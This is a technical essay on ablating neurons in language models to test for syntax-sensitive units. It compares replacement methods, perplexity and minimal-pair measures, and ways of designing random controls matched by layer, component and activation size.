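The researcher switches off the chosen neurons by replacing their activations rather than removing them, because the next layer requires a number from each neuron. The three common replacements are all independent of the current sentence. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a collection of text, and resampling ablation uses the neuron's activation on another, randomly chosen input.

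Take a neuron with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its activation is nearly always between 7 and 9, and everything it conveys about a particular sentence lies in this small variation. The 8 is a constant. Later layers received it on practically every input during training, and their weights are adjusted to it. The three methods change the neuron by very different amounts:

| Method | New activation | Average squared change |
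|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 8² + 0.5² = 64.25 |
| Mean | 8 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Resampling | usually between 7 and 9 | 2 × 0.5² = 0.50 |

All three ablations remove the same information, which is where the neuron's activation was in its range. But under zero ablation, losing that information accounts for only 0.25 of the 64.25, or 0.4%. The rest comes from removing the constant. Zero is 16 standard deviations from the neuron's mean, and the later layers may never have processed a value like it.

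This matters for syntax-sensitive neurons because a neuron can qualify as one even if its mean activation differs only slightly between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If the example neuron averaged 8.1 on 500 grammatical sentences and 7.9 on 500 ungrammatical ones, its t-score would be about 6.3. Setting it to zero would change its activation by about 8, forty times the 0.2 difference for which it was selected. If perplexity rose sharply, one could not tell whether the cause was losing the grammatical signal or losing the constant. If a neuron's mean is 0, zero ablation and mean ablation are the same, so the problem does not arise.

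Mean ablation preserves a neuron's average contribution, but it can also produce unfamiliar activations. Suppose a neuron is near 4 when the subject is plural and near −4 when it is singular. If the two cases are equally common, its mean is about 0, a value it never has on real text. Similarly, if exactly one of two neurons is active at a time, setting both to their means creates a combination that no sentence produces.

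Resampling uses only values that the neuron really takes, but it can insert false information. In the same example, "The author laughs" might receive the value from a sentence with a plural subject, which would push the model towards "laugh". The inserted value would cause this error even if the model could have predicted "laughs" without the neuron by using information from elsewhere. Researchers also have to decide whether to take the values for all ablated neurons from the same input, which preserves natural combinations, or to draw each value separately, which may create impossible ones. Because the result depends on the draw, they need to repeat the procedure and average the results.

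*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, either because the model treats the input as a different one or because the value conflicts with the rest of the model's state. Only deletion measures how much the model depended on the component.

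Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked their result with a form of mean ablation. Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88 points, almost the same as with zero ablation, but ablating random units lowered it by 5.82 points instead of 1.68. The gap between selected and random units shrank from 5.93 points to 2.06.

This check is hard to interpret because they describe the replacement as the mean over "all units in all layers", which suggests one shared number rather than a separate mean for each unit. In five of the models, the mean was so close to zero that using it amounted to zeroing the units again, and the results for the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more. The correlation was lower in Gemma (0.766) and GPT2-XL (0.541), and the additional harm from random units probably comes mostly from these two models. In GPT2-XL, the mean was often clearly different from zero, so a shared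 value could have pushed many units outside their normal range. The experiment therefore does not show how much damage would remain if each unit received its own mean.

### The search for a less harmful replacement

In optimal ablation, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model. They find this constant by starting from the component's mean output and adjusting it by gradient descent.

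On average, the optimal constant does the least damage of any uninformative replacement. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they do at least as much damage. Resampling inserts a different value each time, and its average damage over those values cannot be lower than the damage from the best single value. Since all four methods remove the same information, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of the optimal constant to spoofing.

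They compared the methods on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component did not come from losing the information it carried. The comparison covers a single task, and the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the share may be quite different for individual neurons.

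Optimal ablation can understate a neuron's importance in the syntax test. If most of the sentences had singular subjects, the best constant for a neuron that stores the subject's number would be one that signals "singular", and the ablated model would still predict most verbs correctly. The sentences should therefore contain singular and plural subjects equally often. A fair comparison would also require fitting new constants for every random set of neurons, so the control would take more compute.

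Also in 2024, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed replacing each neuron's value with its most common value, which they call peak ablation. Most of the neurons they examined had values centred on zero, but a minority had a different centre or two peaks. When a neuron has two peaks, its most common value is one it actually takes, but its mean may not be.

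They tested the method by ablating random neurons inside the attention heads of four models. With half of these neurons ablated, the perplexity of Mistral-7B rose from 6.6 to 10.5 when the neurons were set to peak values, 11.4 when set to means and 12.1 when set to zero (converted here from the losses they report). Resampling raised it to between 92 and 358, but the substituted values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so they were less natural than values from ordinary sentences. The ranking did not hold in an image model, where peak, mean and zero ablation did not differ significantly, or in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, where values from random tokens gave the lowest loss once 90% of the neurons were ablated.

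Despite both proposals, the later studies by Duan and colleagues and by Kryvosheieva and colleagues still zeroed neurons. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* intervened more narrowly, changing its selected neurons only when the input to the nonlinear function was negative.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* cites Li and Janson on the dangers of zeroing and recommends activation patching, in which a component receives the activation it had on another chosen example. That example has to differ from the original before the verb, as "The keys on the cabinet" differs from "The key on the cabinet". If the two sentences of a minimal pair first differ at the verb, patching from the ungrammatical one into the grammatical one would leave the probability of "laughs" unchanged, because the activations that determine it are the same in both.

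Patching is also a narrower test than the other methods because it removes only what differs between the two examples and keeps whatever else the neuron conveys about the sentence. This helps when testing whether a neuron carries grammatical number, but it is a drawback when testing whether the model needs the neuron at all.

### What to report

A statement such as "we ablated 1% of the neurons" doesn't give enough detail for anyone to repeat the experiment. The description should specify whether "neuron" means an MLP neuron, an entry of a block's output, or a hidden dimension of the running vector. It should also give the number of units ablated in each layer and specify whether the ranking covered the whole model or each layer separately.

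Token positions matter both when recording activations and when replacing them. If a researcher selected units at the last token and ablated them only there, the scores for the sentence's words could not change, however important the units were. Some hidden dimensions also have extremely large values at particular tokens, so including or excluding those tokens can determine the result.

Readers need to know which text supplied the replacement means or resampled activations, and whether each neuron received its own value. Reporting the neurons' usual means and standard deviations would show how far the ablation moved them. If the selected neurons have large means and the random ones do not, zeroing the selected set will do more harm even if it carries no more information. In that case, the researcher should repeat both ablations, replacing each activation with that neuron's own mean.

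An adequate description for GPT-2 small might read: "At every token, after each of the 12 layers, we replaced each selected hidden dimension (92 of 9,216, ranked over the whole model) with its own mean. We computed the means on 5,000 sentences we used for neither selection nor testing."

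## Measuring perplexity on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences

Duan and colleagues measured the effect of switching off the neurons by the rise in perplexity on grammatical sentences. That rise shows how much worse the model predicts correct English, but a researcher also needs the perplexity on ungrammatical sentences to see whether the model has become worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

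### Loss and perplexity

The loss of a sentence with T tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to those tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

PPL = exp(L)

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Suppose a model reads "The author laughs loudly." and gives a probability of 0.001 to "author", 0.002 to "laughs", 0.02 to "loudly" and 0.25 to the full stop. This example leaves out the first token because it has no context. The negative logarithms are 6.91, 6.21, 3.91 and 1.39. Their average is 4.61, so the perplexity is exp(4.61), or about 100. A model that gave equal probability to 100 possible tokens at every step would have the same perplexity.

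Suppose the model gives "laugh" a probability of 0.0005, a quarter of what it gives "laughs", and the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same. The ungrammatical sentence then has a loss of 4.95 and a perplexity of 141.

Perplexity requires no labels or task, because the next token in the text is always the right answer. It also uses every token, so a researcher can break the loss down by position to see where ablation raises it. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* broke down the loss this way for Llama 3.1 8B. Compared with a control that raised overall perplexity equally, ablating the selected neurons increased loss on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, but not on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

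Perplexity can also rise from damage before any answer changes. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. They found three such neurons in a model with 70 billion parameters and tested them on the question "What is the capital of France?". The model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.738 with one of the three set to zero, and 0.457 with two set to zero. "Paris" was still the most probable token, so an accuracy test would have shown no difference, but the loss on that token rose from 0.30 to 0.78. With all three at zero, the loss was 12.2 and "Paris" ranked 30,698th.

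However, perplexity is sensitive to every kind of damage, and a slight general deterioration can raise it more than the loss of subject-verb agreement does.

### Four patterns

The ungrammatical sentence helps to separate these cases because it has almost the same words, topic and length as the grammatical one. If ablation removed information about the meaning of "loudly", the model would predict both sentences worse. If it removed only information about agreement, the ungrammatical sentence would become easier to predict.

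| Change in loss | Preference for the grammatical sentence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Both rise equally | Unchanged | General damage |
| The grammatical sentence rises more | Weaker or reversed | Loss of information that favoured the correct form, or collapse of the whole model |
| The ungrammatical sentence rises more | Stronger | Loss of neurons that made errors more probable or helped the model continue after one |
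| Neither rises | Unchanged | The model can predict these sentences without the neurons |

"Preference" here means only that the model gives one sentence a higher probability than the other.

Perplexity may rise more on the ungrammatical sentences even when a researcher selected the neurons for their response to grammar. Some of those neurons may respond to an error that has already occurred and help the model predict what follows it. Ablating them would make the words after "laugh" harder to predict without changing the model's choice between "laughs" and "laugh". The ablation might also remove neurons that keep the model from being overconfident. Improbable tokens would then become even less probable, which would raise perplexity more on the ungrammatical sentence.

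If neither loss rises, other neurons may have supplied the same information, or the replacement value may have been so close to the ablated neurons' usual activations that the ablation changed very little.

Comparing perplexity on two kinds of sentence can show more precisely what an ablation removed. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), a study of word meaning, selected neurons in GPT-2 that distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. Ablating those selective for the financial sense of "bank" raised perplexity on sentences about financial institutions but not on sentences about river banks. Ablating neurons that did not distinguish the senses had a negligible effect on either. Without the river bank sentences, it would have been unclear whether the model had lost one sense of the word or the word altogether.

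### The difference between the changes

To reduce the comparison to one number, subtract the change in loss on the grammatical sentence from the change on the ungrammatical one:

D = ΔL(ungrammatical) − ΔL(grammatical)

Each ΔL is the loss after ablation minus the loss before it. Rearranging the terms gives

D = [L(ungrammatical) − L(grammatical)] after ablation − [L(ungrammatical) − L(grammatical)] before ablation

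The bracketed quantity is the margin by which the model prefers the grammatical sentence, so D is the change in that margin. D is negative if the ablation weakened the preference, zero if it did not change it, and positive if it strengthened it.

Take a pair with losses of 4.0 and 4.5, and two ablations:

| | Intact | Ablation A | Ablation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, grammatical | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
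| Loss, ungrammatical | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Perplexity, grammatical | 54.6 | 148.4 | 148.4 |
| Perplexity, ungrammatical | 90.0 | 244.7 | 134.3 |
| Margin | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | | 0 | −0.6 |

Both ablations raise the perplexity of the grammatical sentence from 54.6 to 148.4, but ablation A preserves the model's preference for that sentence over the ungrammatical one, while ablation B reverses it. If both sentences have five tokens, the intact model assigns the grammatical sentence exp(5 × 0.5) ≈ 12 times the probability of the ungrammatical one. This ratio is still 12 after ablation A but falls to 0.6 after ablation B.

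Kumon and Yanaka (2026) use a similar quantity in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. They studied words such as "any", which English allows in a sentence that begins with "No" but not in the same sentence beginning with "The". They measured the log-ratio of the probability of "any" in the first context to its probability in the second, then exchanged a component's activations between the two contexts and measured the log-ratio again. Their score is the first log-ratio minus the second. This is D with the sign reversed, except that they compare one word in two contexts rather than two words, such as "laughs" and "laugh", in one context. They chose this form because whether "any" is grammatical doesn't depend on which other word could have replaced it.

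A negative D does not prove that the damage was specific to grammar. Suppose an ablation damages GPT-2 so badly that it gives all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Both losses become ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8. The loss has risen by 6.8 on the grammatical sentence and by 6.3 on the ungrammatical one, so D is −0.5 only because the model no longer distinguishes between tokens. Researchers should report both losses along with D so that readers can detect such a collapse. If the ablated model consistently gives the ungrammatical sentence the lower loss over many pairs, collapse is a less likely explanation, because a collapsed model should favour each sentence about equally often. Even then, the ablated model may just favour whichever form is more frequent.

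The comparison with random neurons can use D instead of the rise in perplexity. It then tests whether ablating the targeted neurons lowers D more than ablating random ones.

### Why raw perplexity points mislead

Because perplexity grows exponentially with the loss, the same deterioration produces more points on a sentence that was already hard to predict. Ablation A added 1.0 nat to both sentences, but it raised perplexity by 93.8 points on the grammatical one and 154.7 on the ungrammatical one. Anyone comparing the points would conclude that it had harmed the ungrammatical sentence more. The ratio of the perplexities does not have this problem. It is 2.72 for both sentences, and its logarithm is the change in loss:

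ln(PPL after ablation / PPL before) = L(after) − L(before)

Qin and colleagues measure damage this way, but use base-10 logarithms. A score of 1 is a tenfold rise in perplexity, or 2.3 nats.

Averaging over sentences makes perplexity points still harder to interpret. A mean rise of 631 points, as in GPT-2, could come from every sentence's perplexity rising from 100 to 731, which would increase the loss on each by about 2 nats. It could also come from 1% of the sentences rising by 63,100 points while the other 99% stayed at 100, in which case the mean loss would have risen by only 0.06 nats.

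There are two ways to summarise the perplexity of N sentences, and they can give very different results:

average of the perplexities = (1/N) · Σ exp(Lᵢ)

exponential of the average loss = exp((1/N) · Σ Lᵢ)

The average of the sentences' perplexities is always at least as high as the exponential of their average loss. Two sentences with losses of 3 and 7 have perplexities of 20 and 1,097, which average 558, while the exponential of their average loss is exp(5) = 148. A few very bad sentences can almost entirely determine the average perplexity. If every sentence starts at a perplexity of 100 and 1% of them rise to 63,200, the average perplexity rises to 731, while the exponential of the average loss rises to 107.

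Duan and colleagues' statistical test seems to treat each sentence as one observation, so their 631-point figure is probably an average of per-sentence perplexities. A median or histogram of the changes in loss would show which of the two scenarios is closer to what happened.

Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of V tokens, which has a perplexity of V and a loss of ln V, is a baseline for judging the size of a change. For GPT-2, a rise from 100 to 731 is about a third of the way to uniform guessing in nats (2.0 of 6.2), but only 1.3% of the way in perplexity points. A stricter baseline is a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. Its perplexity on ordinary text is well below V, so an ablated model can do worse than this baseline while still far from uniform guessing.

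Perplexity can exceed the vocabulary size, which is its value under uniform guessing, because a damaged model can put nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. Qin and colleagues raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Wikipedia text from 10.88 to 1.48 million, more than eleven times its vocabulary size, by setting five neurons to zero. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three neurons raised it from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. They found most such neurons at the outputs of feed-forward blocks, which may also be where Duan and colleagues ablated theirs. If a selection happened to include one of these destructive neurons, perplexity would soar whether or not the others had anything to do with syntax.

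### Sentence length and tokenization

A long sentence has a lower total probability than a short one because its probability is the product of more numbers below 1. Dividing the total loss by the number of tokens, T, corrects for this, but it also shrinks the effect of a single word. The two sentences of a minimal pair share every token before they differ, so the losses on those tokens cancel in D. Suppose an ablation reduces the preference for "laughs" over "laugh" by 3 nats and changes nothing else. D is then −0.6 in a sentence of five tokens and −0.15 in one of twenty. If the researcher sums the losses instead of averaging them, D is −3 in both.

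Another solution is to measure only the critical word. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". When the error depends on several words together, researchers commonly compare the probabilities or perplexities of whole sentences. BLiMP allows both approaches to some extent. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) reports that 40 of BLiMP's 67 sets are annotated with the word at which the two sentences diverge in grammaticality.

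Splitting D into the contributions of the critical verb and the words after it would help show what the selected neurons do. If most of D comes from the verb, the neurons help the model predict the correct form. If most of it comes from later words, they probably affect how the model continues after an error.

The comparison is harder when the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives the two sentences different numbers of tokens. If it keeps the grammatical verb whole but splits the ungrammatical one in two, the grammatical sentence might have five tokens and a total loss of 20, and the ungrammatical sentence six tokens and a total loss of 21. The grammatical sentence then has the higher total probability, but the ungrammatical one has the lower average loss (3.5 against 4.0) because the second piece of a split word is usually easy to predict from the first.

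Unequal sentence lengths also affect D. Suppose general damage adds 1 nat to the loss on every token, and the two sentences in a pair have 6 and 5 tokens. D is then 0 if the researcher averages the losses, but 1 (6 − 5) if the researcher adds them up. The simplest remedy is to use only pairs whose sentences have the same number of tokens.

Tokenization also limits comparisons between models. If two models have the same total loss of 20 on a sentence, but one splits it into five tokens and the other into four, their perplexities are 54.6 and 148.4. GPT-2 and Pythia use different tokenizers, which is another reason not to compare their rises in perplexity, although the effect is probably small for BLiMP's short sentences. Within one model, the tokens are the same before and after ablation, so tokenization doesn't affect the change in loss on a sentence.

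### Accuracy as an alternative

Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured accuracy on minimal pairs instead of perplexity. For sentences of equal length, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the margin is positive. Accuracy stays the same when an ablation damages both sentences equally, as ablation A does, but falls when a correct pair becomes incorrect, as under ablation B. Accuracy also has a fixed scale, on which guessing scores 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, treat a score close to 90% as roughly human performance on BLiMP, based on how often individual English speakers chose the intended sentence.

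Accuracy ignores the size of the preference. If 100 pairs all have a margin of 0.5, an ablation that lowers every margin to 0.1 removes most of the preference but leaves accuracy at 100%. Lowering the margins by another 0.2 drops accuracy to 0%. Real margins vary, so real accuracy changes more gradually, but it still depends on how many pairs were close to zero before the ablation. A model with small margins can get many more pairs wrong after an ablation that barely changes its probabilities, while a model with large margins can get no more wrong after a severe one. This may partly explain why the drop in accuracy varied so widely between Kryvosheieva and colleagues' models, though the accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell.

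The same collapse that makes D negative also lowers accuracy towards 50%. Accuracy depends only on the difference between two sentences, so a model could become unable to write a coherent sentence and still score well. The loss on the grammatical sentences shows how much worse the model predicts correct English, D shows how far its preference for the correct form has shifted, and accuracy shows in how many pairs that preference has flipped. The choice between these measures can decide the outcome of an experiment, as it did in Timkey's study of attention heads.

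Researchers should report whichever measure they use separately for each grammatical contrast. Kulmizev and Nivre warn that aggregate scores reduce syntax to a single, uniform phenomenon. If D were −0.6 for agreement and 0.6 for ellipsis, the average would be 0, and the ablation would appear to have no effect on grammar.

### Whether probability measures grammaticality

Perplexity, D and accuracy all depend on the probabilities of sentences, and a grammatical sentence can be improbable. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) show in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People write about one moon far more often than about several, and here that difference affects the probability more than the grammatical error does.

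Hu and colleagues explain when probability can still reveal something about grammar. In their account, a writer has a message m, which occurs with probability P(m), and makes an error in expressing it with a small probability ε. If K different errors are possible, the correct sentence s and a sentence s′ with one error have approximately these probabilities:

P(s) ≈ P(m) · (1 − ε)

P(s′) ≈ P(m) · (ε/K) · (1 − ε)

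The factor 1 − ε in the second line is the probability of making no further error. Dividing the first line by the second gives

P(s) / P(s′) ≈ K/ε

The probability of the message cancels out, so with ε = 0.01 and K = 20, the grammatical sentence is 2,000 times as probable as its partner, however unusual the message is. But this holds only if both sentences express the same message. "The moon emerge" is also one error away from "The moon emerges", so most of its probability comes from that message, which is much more common.

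Hu and colleagues tested the account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning. Differences in log-probability within pairs also correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. Without pairing, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. For GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time (chance is 50%), even after corrections for length and word frequency. In matched pairs, both models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time.

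Critics see the poor separation as a failure of the models. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative, and that a model that needs the comparison differs from them in an important way. Hu and colleagues reply that poor separation should be expected, because unmatched sentences express messages that differ greatly in probability.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked whether models also contain a signal of grammaticality distinct from probability. They took sentences from news text and books, and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words at random. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of sentence apart using a model's activations at the last token, and tested it on BLiMP and two other collections not used in training. In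 six models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters, the classifier separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did. It was worse than probability at distinguishing plausible from implausible sentences when both were grammatical, which suggests that it responds to form more than to meaning.

On BLiMP, the classifier's scores had a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.31 with the sentences' log-probabilities, but the two are not independent. Wang and colleagues could also predict log-probability moderately well from the same kind of activations, explaining 51% to 73% of its variance. On Dutch minimal pairs, the classifier trained on English did worse than probability in all four models they tested.

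Li and Kim reached a similar conclusion with an even simpler classifier, which uses only the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They applied it to 25 models and found that neither plausibility nor other properties of the sentences could fully explain the separation between the two.

This dispute matters more for some outcomes of an ablation test than for others. A rise in perplexity on grammatical sentences alone combines changes in how the model handles grammar with changes in what it expects people to write about. D compares sentences with nearly the same message, which removes much of the second component but not all of it. When a pair differs in the noun instead of the verb, as in "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge", an ablation could change D just by making plural subjects less probable.

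The score of such a classifier could serve as an additional outcome, but it could not replace probability, because probing does not show what the model's predictions depend on. Ablation can also make the score misleading. If the classifier reads the ablated neurons directly, its score will change even if the rest of the model never used them. If it reads a later layer, the ablation may have pushed that layer's activations outside the range in the classifier's training data, and the score may no longer reflect grammaticality.

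## Building the random control

The damage from a targeted ablation is hard to interpret without knowing how much damage the same procedure does to other neurons. The random control measures this, and the result depends heavily on which neurons the researcher samples from. Researchers usually ablate as many random neurons as targeted ones, as Duan and colleagues did.

### What equal numbers hold constant

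Ablating more neurons usually does more damage, whatever they do. If a researcher ablated 467 syntax-sensitive neurons and only 100 random ones, the selected set could raise perplexity more because it was larger. Ablating equal numbers rules out this explanation, because both runs then overwrite the same share of the model's activations at every token.

A random draw from the whole model will also include some of the selected neurons. These make up 5.07% of GPT-2's neurons, so a random set of 467 contains about 24 of them on average, and usually between 14 and 33.

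This overlap makes the control slightly too harmful. Suppose the targeted ablation adds 2 nats to the loss, and every selected neuron contributes equally. The 24 shared neurons would then add about 0.1 nats in the random run, making the gap between the two runs about 5% too small. The bias equals the share of neurons ablated, so it is 1% when 1% of the model's neurons are ablated and 25% when a quarter are.

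Researchers can avoid the overlap by excluding the selected neurons from the draw. In their study of language-selective units, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the most selective 0.125% and drew the random control from the other 99.875%. This slightly changes the test, which now shows whether ablating the selected neurons does more harm than ablating unselected ones, rather than a typical set of the same size drawn from all neurons. At 5% the two methods give nearly the same result, but a paper should state which it used.

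Excluding the top-ranked neurons can still leave relevant ones in the pool. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that some of their random units may also be strongly language-selective. In GPT-2, a random draw of 467 from the remaining 8,749 neurons would include about 25 of the 467 that ranked just below the cutoff. If those neurons also help the model with syntax, the control ablation does more damage, which makes the test harder to pass.

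### Damage at several sizes

Researchers can also vary the size of the two sets. AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% and 1% of units, and an equal number of random units each time. In a model with 131,072 hidden dimensions, that is 164 to 1,311 units.

A natural way to present the results is to plot damage against the share of neurons ablated, with one curve for the selected neurons and one for the random ones. If the random set can include selected neurons, both curves start at zero and meet again when the researcher ablates the whole model, because the two sets are then identical. A test at one size shows only one point on each curve, and a researcher who chooses that size after seeing the results can pick the point where the gap is widest.

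The best set size for one model may be a poor choice for another. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, intervening on 2% of the neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but doubling it in Qwen3 8B took 5%. Random controls raised perplexity far less in all three models.

The shape of the curve can show whether the damage comes from many neurons or from a few. Qin and colleagues identified four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and ablated every combination of them. Perplexity was 17.9 in the intact model, below 18.5 with any one of the four set to zero, between 22.7 and 24.9 with any three, and 1.59 million with all four.

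Suppose a selection ranked three of these neurons near the top and the fourth much lower. The perplexity curve would stay almost flat until the ablated share included the fourth neuron, then jump by several orders of magnitude. A smooth rise would suggest that many neurons each contribute a little. For a fair comparison of shapes, the random sets should also be nested, so that the random 1% contains the random 0.5%.

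### Matching by layer

Comparing the selected neurons with an equal number of random ones can be unfair if the selected neurons sit in layers where any ablation does more harm. Random neurons drawn from the whole model are spread almost evenly across layers, at about 39 per layer in GPT-2.

Suppose that zeroing any neuron in GPT-2's last layer adds 0.004 nats to the loss, and zeroing one anywhere else adds 0.001, whatever the neuron does. If 300 of the 467 selected neurons are in the last layer, the targeted ablation adds 300 × 0.004 + 167 × 0.001 ≈ 1.37 nats. A random set of the same size with 39 neurons in that layer adds 0.58 nats. The selected neurons would pass the test by a wide margin even though syntax played no part in the damage. A random control with the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set would also add 1.37 nats.

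Late layers may be sensitive to ablation. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* suggests that later layers can partly repair damage done in earlier ones, but that no layers remain to repair damage near the end of the network. The study proposes this to explain one of its results and does not test it directly.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* used a layer-matched control. The paper found 5,228 MLP neurons across 32 layers of Llama-3-8B that help predict whether the next word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. It ablated them and counted how often the predicted next word changed class, then ablated an equal number of random neurons in each layer.

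| Word class | Changed after ablating selected neurons | Changed after ablating random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

The number of selected neurons ranged from 84 in layer 31 to 231 in layer 24. A random draw from the whole model would have put about 163 in each layer, almost twice as many as were selected in layer 31 and 30% fewer than in layer 24. The control instead matched the number selected in each layer, so the uneven spread over layers cannot explain the gap between the perplexity changes of 41.2% and 3.6%.

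However, the way the researchers selected the neurons might explain much of the difference from the random control. They used integrated gradients, a method that scales a neuron's activation from zero to its actual value in steps and adds up how strongly the predicted probability responds. The resulting score estimates how much the prediction depends on the neuron. The researchers therefore removed neurons they already had reason to expect would affect the prediction, and found that it changed, but they chose the random neurons without using this score.

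A better control was already available in their data. For each sentence, they kept the 5% of neurons in each layer with the highest scores. They then took the 100 that appeared most often for each word class and discarded those that a statistical test showed had no significant preference for any class. Their counts by layer add up to 6,623 candidates, of which they discarded 1,395. The discarded neurons matter for predicting words, but apparently not for any one class. Ablating them, and comparing the result with ablating the same number of selected neurons from the same layers, would have shown whether a neuron's preference for a word class matters beyond its general importance.

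Layer matching works less well when the selected neurons are concentrated in a few layers. If 300 of the 768 hidden dimensions in a layer belong to the selected set, only 468 remain for the control. Any two draws of 300 from these would share about 192, so repeated draws would give similar results and would be a poor measure of how much random sets vary.

### Matching by component

Ablation does much more damage in some parts of a layer than in others. Qin and colleagues ranked the neurons that feed the inner layer of the feed-forward blocks in Llama-3.2-1B and ablated the top 1,000, which raised perplexity from 17.9 to 307. The four neurons whose ablation raised it to 1.59 million belong to a class they found mostly at the output of these blocks. If a researcher selected neurons at the output and drew the random neurons from the inner layer, the random ablation could look harmless because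 of where those neurons were.

*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* drew its random units from the same components as the selected ones. It trained small bilingual models with the GPT-2 architecture, each combining English with one of 15 other languages. In each component, it selected the 5% of units with the highest t-scores on BLiMP's English sentences. This gave 3,223 units across three parts of the attention mechanism and the inner MLP layers. For the control, it averaged over five random draws.

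Ablating the selected attention and MLP units lowered BLiMP accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random ones. The attention units accounted for slightly more of the damage than the MLP units. Ablating selected hidden dimensions did almost exactly as much harm as ablating random ones.

Ablating hidden dimensions produced no gap in the bilingual models, but Duan and colleagues found a large one after ablating nearly the same number. The bilingual models have 12 layers of 768 hidden dimensions, as GPT-2 small does, so 5% of the total is 461, compared with the 467 that Duan and colleagues ablated. The studies used different selection rules, training data and outcome measures, any of which could explain the different results. If Duan and colleagues ablated the output of the feed-forward blocks rather than the running vector, the interventions also differed.

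The random control has to use the same inputs as the targeted ablation. In another experiment, the researchers added a translation before each English sentence. Ablating the selected hidden dimensions now lowered accuracy by nearly 5%, but ablating random ones also did more harm than before. A control from the experiment without translations would have made the selected dimensions look more important than they were.

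The component-matched control may still differ from the selected units in depth. Without the translation, most of the selected units were in the middle layers, peaking in layers 5 to 7, and with it most were in layers 10 and 11. The study drew the random units from the same components but does not report matching them by layer. Part of the gap between 3% and 1% could therefore come from the selected units' layers.

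### Matching by activation size

Even within the same layer and component, zeroing can change some neurons' activations more than others. For a neuron with a mean activation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average squared change is 0.26. For the earlier example neuron, with a mean of 8 and the same standard deviation, it was 64.25, about 250 times as much.

A few large neurons can dominate the whole ablation. Suppose 457 of the 467 selected neurons are small and 10 are large, while all 467 random neurons are small. The squared changes add up to about 761 for the selected set and 121 for the random set. Both runs replace the same number of activations, but by this measure the targeted run disturbs the model about six times as much, and the 10 large neurons account for 84% of that disturbance. The damage need not grow in proportion, because later layers may make little use of a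 large neuron, but the comparison no longer isolates sensitivity to syntax.

To match by size, a researcher can group the neurons in each layer by the mean and variance of their activations, then replace each selected neuron with a random one from its group. Both statistics have to match because neurons that zeroing changes by the same amount can carry different information. For example, zeroing changes a neuron with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8 about as much as one with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but it removes a signal that varies widely between sentences in the first case and mostly a constant in the second.

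### Outlier dimensions

Matching by size matters most when a model has outlier dimensions, hidden dimensions with unusually large activations. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* cites work that found neurons with activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Setting such a neuron to zero makes a squared change up to 400 times as large as zeroing one of the others. Even storing these activations with less numerical precision can ruin a model's performance.

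A few unusual components can have a disproportionate effect on a language model. According to Qin and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues showed in 2021 that disabling anomalous parameters, which arise during training, can significantly harm the model. In 2024, Sun and colleagues found very large activations that persist at fixed positions across a transformer's layers.

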